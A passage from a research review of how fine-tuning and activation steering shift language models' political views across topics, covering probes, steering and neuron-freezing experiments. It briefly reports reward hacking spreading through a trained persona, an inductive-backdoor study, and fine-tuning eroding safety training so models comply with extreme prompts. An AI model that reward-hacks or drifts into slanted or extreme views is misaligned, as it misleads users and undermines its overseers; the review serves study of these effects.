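Here Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a normal curve, and β is how steeply the behaviour spreads. For unsafe medical advice spreading to home repairs, one line fitted all five models closely (R² = .97). Common ways of restraining training, such as penalizing large weights, mostly moved a model down the same line, so the behaviour spread less only because the model had learned less of it. Training only the last three layers reduced β for unsafe advice, but not for flattery. Nobody has tried it on political views. The equivalent check for data mixing would be whether the copies trained on mixed data still gave slanted answers about economics, which the paper doesn't report.

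### Does the model infer a type of person?

Graham and colleagues think the model partly infers who would write the training answers and then answers as that person would on other topics. The model may already have learned in pretraining which opinions and tastes go together, and imitating one familiar type of author may be an easier way to fit 200 answers than learning a separate rule for each.

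Models do associate what people write about other subjects with their politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o posts by Democrats and Republicans on subjects other than politics. They identified each user's party by combining the model's most confident guesses about that user. This gave an F1 score of .69 on Debate.org and .80 on Reddit, compared with .5 for random guessing. Religion and economics gave strong clues, while sports, music, fashion and films gave weaker ones.

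The classical-music data is a better test than the country-music data, because a snobbish music professor has no obvious political party. After training on it, GPT-4.1 moved left on the environment and non-Western politics and right on cultural taste and personal relationships, for an average of only −.03. If training could only push a model left or right, all these views should have moved the same way. The mix is roughly what one might expect from a professor with traditional ideas about manners and liberal ones about pollution. (The paper's text says that this copy leaned left on relationships, but the paper's tables show that the copy's largest rightward shift was on that topic.)

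The Gemma results make that interpretation less certain. The classical-music copy of Gemma had a similar mixture of views, but so did a copy trained on 100 pseudoscientific answers about food safety.

| | Environment | Non-Western politics | Criminal justice | Cultural taste | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, classical music | +.08 | +.10 | −.04 | −.08 | −.19 |
| Gemma, classical music | +.14 | +.06 | +.10 | −.08 | −.06 |
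| Gemma, food pseudoscience | +.15 | +.06 | +.08 | −.07 | −.07 |

Someone who admires Brahms and someone who loves raw milk are different types of people, so it would be odd for a model to give them almost the same politics. Perhaps any strongly opinionated character tends to sound left-wing on the environment and right-wing on relationships, at least to this judge. The mixed results are still evidence against a single shift to the left or right, but they are weaker evidence that the model was portraying a particular person.

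Tone matters as well as content. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in ordinary chatbot style but kept the arguments, the average shift shrank from −.20 to −.13, and extreme answers to the eight open questions fell from 28 to 2 percent. This would happen if the model were picking up clues about the author, since a chatbot's style reveals less about who is speaking. But the chatbot versions were also closer to what GPT-4.1 already wrote, so training on them may have changed the model less.

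*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a trained behaviour can attach to a character. Researchers trained a model while a prompt assigned it a character, such as a playful mentor, and measured the new behaviour's narrowness, or how closely it stayed with that character. When they first taught the model to write as the mentor the way it wrote by default, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) spread much further, and its narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero. The same happened in all nine combinations of character and behaviour. So how widely a trained behaviour spreads seems to depend on how similar the character in training is to the model's usual one.

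In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give the names that people used for birds in the 19th century, a task with no political content. According to Terry, the model then behaved in general as if it were living in the 19th century. It could have learned the harmless old names only as a vocabulary list, but it presumably linked them to the period because a 19th-century author is their most familiar source. This supports the idea that models infer where their training text comes from, though it is much easier to infer a historical period from old bird names than a political party from a taste in music.

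### Word associations and weakened safeguards

The training may instead strengthen associations with the words "left" and "right". Graham and colleagues asked the fine-tuned copies 160 questions about physical direction, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. The original model chose right over left 45 percent of the time. Copies with right-leaning training did so 47 to 49 percent of the time, and copies with left-leaning training 36 to 38 percent. Right-leaning training also raised the rate of choosing starboard over port from 47 percent to between 58 and 62 percent. Choices between east and west didn't change.

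Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, found that irrelevant words in a prompt influenced the output of all 13 language models they tested. For example, when GPT-4o was told that a man likes yellow and asked to complete a sentence about his job, it wrote that he was a school bus driver. Their experiments concern prompts rather than training, but the same learned associations could also affect how models respond to training.

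But such associations can't explain much of the political shift. A model could get from the word "right" to a view on prison sentences only through the word's political meaning, so it would already have connected the economics answers with right-wing politics. The change in answers about physical direction is more likely a side effect of that connection. In Gemma, training on left-leaning economics moved political answers by +.09 but answers about physical direction by only +.02. A word association also wouldn't give the classical-music copy left-wing views on some topics and right-wing views on others.

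Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new data is about. The copy trained on balanced economics data shows some sign of this. The researchers wrote 85 prompts that probed for extreme right-wing views, many of them leading, and had a judge score the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. In one run, the average rose from .09 to .28 after either balanced or right-leaning training. In a rerun, with the scale reversed to match, it rose from .14 to .29 after balanced training and to .40 after right-leaning training. Balanced training therefore produced at least half of the increase seen with right-leaning training. But on the eight open questions, the balanced copy never gave an extreme answer. Weaker safeguards seem to make a model more likely to go along with an extreme prompt, but not to volunteer such views.

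They can't explain the direction of the shift either. In Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison, it was later training that moved models left, so weakening its effect should move any model to the right. That may explain the small rightward effect of the balanced data, but it can't explain why training on left-leaning economics moved the model further left.

Other evidence confirms that political test scores can change after almost any training. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* fine-tuned four open models on four neutral datasets and four with political content. Neutral data changed a model's economic or social score significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and political data did so in 24 of 32. Researchers therefore need to show that a fine-tuned model's political views moved in the direction the data implied, not just that they changed.

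### Sports teams

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on repetitions of a single question about the model's favorite sports team. One copy was trained on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states, and the other on 99 naming teams from the American South. Terry predicted that the coastal copy would become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. He had also registered nine questions in advance, which asked for a rating from 0 to 9 on subjects such as abortion, immigration, gun rights and the two main parties.

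Both copies changed a lot, but in similar ways. On eight of the nine questions, the original model gave the same answer at least 95 percent of the time. The copies' answers varied much more, and some moved several points. On support for gay marriage, the original almost always answered 9, while both copies sometimes answered 1. On support for the US immigration enforcement agency, the original answered 5, while both copies often answered 0. Both copies became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. Terry concludes that the results contradict his prediction and show no clear liberal or conservative tilt.

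He suggests two simpler causes. The original model usually denied having personal opinions, and the training may have taught both copies to state them, or it may have made the copies less coherent. When Terry asked the copies to explain their most unusual ratings, they sometimes defended them. Other times they contradicted the ratings, said they had meant a different number, or wrote nonsense, such as a reply about abortion that mentioned taco ingredients. A third copy trained on favorite colors would have shown how much of the change was related to sports.

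The result doesn't rule out the inferred-person explanation, because the sports training data hardly describes a person. It names 98 favorite teams, far more than one person would have, and the answers have only a region in common. Sports is also among the weaker clues to a person's party in Lee and colleagues' data. The country fan's answers have a consistent voice and express opinions about more than music, and the copy trained on them moved in the expected direction on all ten topics.

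## Looking for a shared left–right dimension inside the model

Fine-tuning a model on one subject often changes its answers on others. But the answers alone don't show whether a single left–right dimension links the issues or the training changed each one separately, just as they don't for a model's default lean. The same limit applies to *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), where prompts with a political framing moved models' economic and social scores together. One would expect this from an internal political dimension, but the paper doesn't claim that the result identifies the mechanism.

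To look for the mechanism, researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers, trained to predict something such as a politician's ideology. If the probe works on new cases, the activations contain that information in a simple form, though the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, they change the activations while the model is writing (*steering*) and check whether the output changes.

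### Predicting a lawmaker's ideology from activations

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) studied three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They wrote the start of each answer, such as "In 2019, Ilhan Omar said that", and recorded the model's activations at that point.

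A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The researchers trained a separate probe on each of these 1,024 heads:

predicted ideology = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

The *x* values are the head's activations and the θ values are the weights. Training uses ridge regression, which finds weights that predict well without being large.

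Kim and colleagues trained the probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists estimate these scores from roll-call votes, placing lawmakers who often vote together close to each other. The scores run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The researchers trained each probe on half the politicians, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured success with the Spearman correlation, which compares the politicians' predicted order with their order by DW-NOMINATE score.

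| | Best linear probe | Best non-linear probe | Average of the 32 best heads | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | .854 | .855 | .870 | .798 |
| Mistral-7B | .846 | .838 | .864 | .764 |
| Vicuna-7B | .861 | .872 | .885 | .720 |

Linear probes on many heads in the middle layers predicted ideology well. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better overall, which suggests a single direction in a head's activations captures most of what the head contains about ideology. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about .15, so the probes weren't just finding patterns in noise.

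The last column of the table shows a test on 400 news outlets. Kim and colleagues asked for statements by outlets such as Fox News and applied the same probes without retraining them. The predictions still matched the ratings of Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically mixed panels rate outlets from left to right. The probes must rely on something more general than memorized scores for individual politicians.

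### Party, reputation and ideology

A correlation of .85 sounds like detailed knowledge of who is more conservative than whom, but knowing each politician's party would produce most of it. In this Congress, the two parties were of similar size and their scores hardly overlapped. Suppose that a probe separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each party at random. If ranks run from 0 to 1, the party averages are .25 and .75, and the variance between them is 1/16. The total variance of the ranks is 1/12, so three quarters of it lies between the parties. The Spearman correlation is then

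ρ = .75 + .25 × (correlation within each party)

If the ordering within each party is random, the last term is zero and ρ is .75. A probe needs a correlation of only about .4 within each party to reach .85. The probes found some differences among Democrats and among Republicans, but party could explain most of their success.

*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026), a student thesis from Brown University, tested how much of the signal comes from a politician's name alone. The prompt asked the model to write the name backwards, a task unrelated to politics. The probes still reached .68 to .77, close to what party alone would give. The model evidently associates the name with the politician's political reputation even when the task doesn't require it.

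The main purpose of Nourji's thesis was to repeat the experiment on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. Their scores also come from roll-call votes.

| | US Congress, 2019–2021 | Three US Congresses, 1999–2005 | European Parliament | US names written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | .854 | .828–.839 | .415 | .771 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .881 | .866–.874 | .667 | .682 |
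| Qwen-2.5-7B | .833 | .798–.813 | .458 | .692 |

The probes predicted the ideology of European politicians much less well. The age of the data can't be the main reason, because American politicians from the same years were nearly as easy to place as recent ones. The models may have seen less text about individual European politicians, or the left–right dimension of a 15-country parliament may not match the American one well.

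Nourji also ranked every head by how well it predicted ideology. The American and European rankings correlated at .85 to .92, but each correlated at only .48 to .62 with the ranking from the backwards-name task. The same parts of the model therefore carry information about both political systems. They may still represent the two systems differently, because one head's activations can contain many directions. Nourji could have tested this by using the American probes to predict European scores, as Kim and colleagues did with news outlets.

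### Steering nine issues with one direction

Kim and colleagues then used the probes' weights to steer the models. At each word, they changed the activations of the most predictive heads:

new activation = old activation + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the probe's direction, σ is the usual spread of the activations, and α sets the strength. Positive values of α should make the text more conservative and negative values more liberal. Values above 30 or below −30 mostly produced incoherent text.

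Three models, run under different settings, wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues: guns, immigration, abortion, the climate, free speech, trust in science, social media regulation, same-sex marriage, and LGBTQ+ rights in general. GPT-4o rated the politics of each essay's writer on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters (an intraclass correlation of .91).

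When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the rating was .61 for Llama-2, .40 for Mistral and .38 for Vicuna. It was positive on all nine issues, strongest on immigration and abortion, and weaker on subjects such as free speech and trust in science. In Llama-2, steering the earlier two thirds of the layers produced a correlation of .54, while steering the later ones had no effect (−.02). So the direction influences what the models write on issues that did not appear in the probes' training prompts.

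The essays also show that a model can sound conservative without taking a conservative position. When the researchers steered Llama-2 to the right on same-sex marriage, it wrote that people should be able to marry someone of either gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. It supported a 2024 law promoting nuclear power whichever way they steered it, and only its reasons changed, from equity and the climate to energy security and distrust of Russia and China. The nine main issues also don't cover taxes or welfare, although a separate test on a car workers' strike gave a correlation of .47.

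Even a perfect result on all nine issues wouldn't prove that they share one representation. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model represents its views on taxes and immigration along two directions at right angles, *t* and *m*. The name of a Republican senator activates the conservative end of both. A probe trained on politicians would then find a direction in between:

d = (t + m) / √2

Politicians take positions on many issues at once, so a direction learned from them may combine a separate direction for each issue. Adding one unit of such a combined direction, *d*, moves the model by .71 on taxes and .71 on immigration, even though its views on the two issues are unrelated. Adding only the tax direction, *t*, would leave immigration unchanged. A better test would learn a direction from one issue and use it to steer answers about another.

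### The same direction in other tasks

If the direction represents a general political outlook, steering along it should affect any task that involves political judgement. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Tianyi Zhang, 2025) used Kim and colleagues' method to steer Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and tested them on other tasks.

In one task, the models judged whether each of 240 political statements leaned liberal or conservative. Steering Llama-2 strongly to the left made it call most of them conservative, and steering it to the right made it call most of them liberal, much as a partisan might see everyone else as being on the other side. Qwen did the same in four of five settings, but Llama-3.1 did the opposite in four of five, calling more statements liberal when Zhang steered it to the left. Steering Llama-3.1 to the left may simply have made it more likely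 to produce the word "liberal".

The settings differed in how many heads Zhang steered, and each correlation between steering and labels is based on only seven averages. With so few points, a correlation weaker than about .75 could easily be chance. Five of the 15 correlations are that weak, including the exceptions for Qwen (.35) and Llama-3.1 (−.55).

In another task, Zhang asked the models whether a liberal would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and asked the same about a conservative. The models nearly always answered Biden for the liberal, however strongly Zhang steered them. For the conservative, Llama-3.1's answers shifted in the expected direction, Qwen's hardly changed, and Llama-2 became more likely to answer Biden when steered to the right. Zhang concludes that political language and voting may depend on partly separate structures inside the model.

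The voting task is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the prompt already gives the voter's ideology. A model that became more conservative should still know that liberals mostly vote for Democrats, so the task measures the model's knowledge of other people's behaviour. Asking the model for its own choice, with no persona, would be a fairer test. Zhang also suggests that safety training may make answers about elections harder to move.

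In a third task, which is closer to ordinary use, Zhang asked Llama-2 to rewrite the statements neutrally, and the rewrites leaned in the direction of the steering. When Zhang steered the model to the left, its rewrite of a statement about transgender students added a reference to "systemic oppression." A University of Chicago master's thesis that shares the paper's main title, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), applies the method to an image generator and reports that steering changed the people and style in its images. The direction evidently affects more than the wording of policy statements, but these tasks don't show whether it is one dimension or a mixture.

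### Separate directions for economic and social views

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, looked for several political directions instead of one. They divided politics into four dimensions, each with a left and a right end:

- economic: equality or market
- diplomatic: global or national
- civil: liberty or authority
- society: progress or tradition

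GPT-4o used 970 news headlines to write left- and right-leaning statements for each dimension. The researchers fed the statements to eight open models and calculated a direction for every dimension in every layer. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Cosine similarity also indicates how far steering should spread. If *a* and *b* are directions of length 1 in the same layer, adding α units of *a* changes the model's position along *b* by

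α × cosine(a, b)

In layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, the direction for economic equality and the one for civil authority had a similarity of .85. Pushing the model to the left on economics in that layer would therefore also push it towards authority, which Hu and colleagues count as right-wing. By layer 28, the similarity was −.17, so the same push would move the model slightly towards liberty, as a left–right bundle predicts.

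The researchers interpret this as the model confusing left and right in its early layers and separating them later. But the figure for layer 8 may have little to do with politics. The method behind both figures finds the direction that varies most across the pairs of statements. Since left and right statements hardly differed in the early layers, that direction could reflect sentence length or style there, which would look similar in every dimension. This method was also the least accurate of the three tested. At its best, its average accuracy in distinguishing left from right was 50 to 84 percent, depending on the model, compared with 92 to 96 percent for linear probes.

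The probes' accuracy on new material is better evidence for separate dimensions. A probe trained on a single left–right axis did well on statements like those in its training data, but less well on statements from an online political quiz and a media-bias website. The probes for the four separate dimensions stayed accurate. If one axis contained everything the models represent about politics, dividing it into four shouldn't have helped. But GPT-4o worked from keywords such as "equality" and "market", so the four directions may differ partly because the statements use different vocabulary.

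Steering could settle this more directly. In examples from Hu and colleagues, steering a model left or right changed its answers about taxing the rich and about inherited wealth as intended. Both questions are economic, so they don't show whether an economic direction would also change answers about abortion or policing. The tax example also shows that a model's output can hide an internal change. When the researchers steered Mistral-7B to the right, its middle layers favored a negative judgement of the tax, but the last two layers replaced it with the start of a reply that the question was subjective.

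### Neurons that change whatever the topic

Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, whose replication of the cross-topic fine-tuning experiment appeared earlier, looked for the shared part of a model's politics in its neurons. Besides attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward network made up of thousands of neurons, each of which produces one number for each word or word fragment (token). The researchers trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of a model on each of the six topics in the IDEOINST dataset. They ran both copies on the same text and measured how much each neuron's activation differed between them:

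S = √[Σ(a_right − a_left)² / number of tokens]

For each topic, the researchers selected the 5 percent of neurons with the highest scores. They called a neuron *general* if it was on all six lists and *topic-specific* if it was on only some of them. General neurons made up about 4.35 percent of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65 percent. These figures add up to 5 percent because the researchers chose that cut-off, so they aren't evidence that 5 percent of a model is political. The overlap is more informative, since 87 percent of each topic's list was common to all six. If the lists were random, fewer than two neurons in 100 million would be on all of them.

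The label "topic-specific" is somewhat misleading because it would also cover a neuron on five of the six lists. A bigger problem is that the general neurons may have nothing to do with politics. The score isn't adjusted for how active a neuron normally is, so it favors neurons with large activations, which might differ between any two fine-tuned copies. Most of the selected neurons were in the top layers, close to the model's choice of words. The right-leaning answers in IDEOINST also share a style on every topic, often opening with a concession, and some general neurons may help produce that style.

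Researchers could compare copies of the model trained on two non-political styles, such as formal and casual answers about cooking, to see how many of the same neurons appear. Political training can affect non-political answers too, as *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* found with questions about physical direction.

To test what the neurons do, Zhang and colleagues used *activation patching*. They recorded the general neurons' activations in a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted them into the original model while it answered questions, leaving the rest of the model alone. The answers shifted to the right on all topics. When they patched the topic-specific neurons instead, the answers shifted mostly on the matching topic.

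Patching shows that these neurons can carry a general rightward shift, which their overlap alone couldn't show. But the shift was already general in the fine-tuned copies that supplied the activations, and there were nearly seven times as many general neurons as topic-specific ones. The researchers compared the patched model with the original and the fine-tuned copy. Patching an equal number of other highly active neurons would have shown whether the general ones are special.

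### Fine-tuning with the shared neurons frozen

If the general neurons cause the transfer between topics, preventing them from changing during training should reduce it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method they call InhibitFT, which freezes the weights of the general neurons and trains the rest of the model on right-leaning answers about one topic. For comparison, they repeated the training with randomly chosen neurons frozen instead. The table gives the average shift on the other five topics (the RMSE from the earlier section), averaged over the six training topics.

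| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random neurons frozen | General neurons frozen | Reduction from ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .63 | .69 | .42 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .38 | .38 | .23 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | .56 | .55 | .36 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .52 | .51 | .32 | 38% |

The paper claims a reduction of about 20 percent for every model, which understates the result. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shift fell by .21 points, from .63 to .42. This is a reduction of about a third, or 31 percent if the percentage is calculated for each training topic and then averaged. In three of the four models, the paper's percentage matches the drop in points multiplied by 100. The exception is Llama-3.2-3B, where the shift fell by .15 points but the paper claims a reduction of 20.3 percent.

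The effect varied between topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the general neurons cut the spread from crime by 49 percent, but the spread from science by only 8 percent.

Random freezing shows that freezing just any 4 percent or so of the neurons doesn't work. But freezing the neurons that fine-tuning changes most might make a model learn less of anything, and random freezing doesn't test for that. Zhang and colleagues report that the models still shifted as much on the trained topic as they did without freezing. If so, the method did more than weaken the training, unlike most of the restraints that Mukherjee and colleagues tested on unsafe advice. A stronger control would freeze the neurons that change most during non-political training.

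Another of the paper's results is hard to explain if the general neurons are the main route. The researchers also tried longer lists, up to the top 25 percent of neurons for each topic. Each longer list included the shorter one, so the original general neurons stayed frozen, along with many more. Yet the average shift in Llama-3.1-8B rose from .42 to .58, almost as high as with ordinary fine-tuning. The spread also increased in the other three models after training on crime.

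Zhang and colleagues say that longer lists separate general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. That might explain why a model learns less about its training topic, but not why the training spreads more to other topics while the neurons supposedly responsible are frozen. The model may learn the same general lean through parts that aren't frozen, including its attention heads. Even with the best setting, about two thirds of the shift remained, so the general neurons seem to be a convenient route for a broad political shift, but not the only one.

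### From a political direction to moral foundations

None of these experiments measures moral views. No study appears to have steered a model along a political direction and then given it the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* comes closest, but it works in reverse, steering a model along a moral direction and then testing its political views. Its main steering directions compare one foundation, such as care, with ordinary social norms. Adding the care direction makes an answer more concerned with care, but not necessarily less concerned with loyalty or authority. The political test therefore uses a direction that runs from the binding foundations, such as loyalty and authority, to the individualizing ones, such as care.

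They predict that steering towards care will raise a model's scores on values such as benevolence, lower its scores on tradition and conformity, and make its answer to one question about political ideology more liberal. A shift on that question wouldn't show that the model's views on taxes or immigration had moved, because models' descriptions of their own politics can differ from their answers on policy. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) also starts from moral foundations rather than from a political direction.

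The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could learn a political direction from a subject with little moral content, such as bank regulation, and steer a model along that direction while the model answers the MFQ with no persona. If the direction also affects moral views, steering to the right should raise loyalty, authority and purity relative to care and fairness. If steering only makes the model agree more, all five scores should rise and the gap between the two groups should stay the same. Researchers could repeat the test with random directions of the same length to measure how much the scores change when the activations are merely disturbed.
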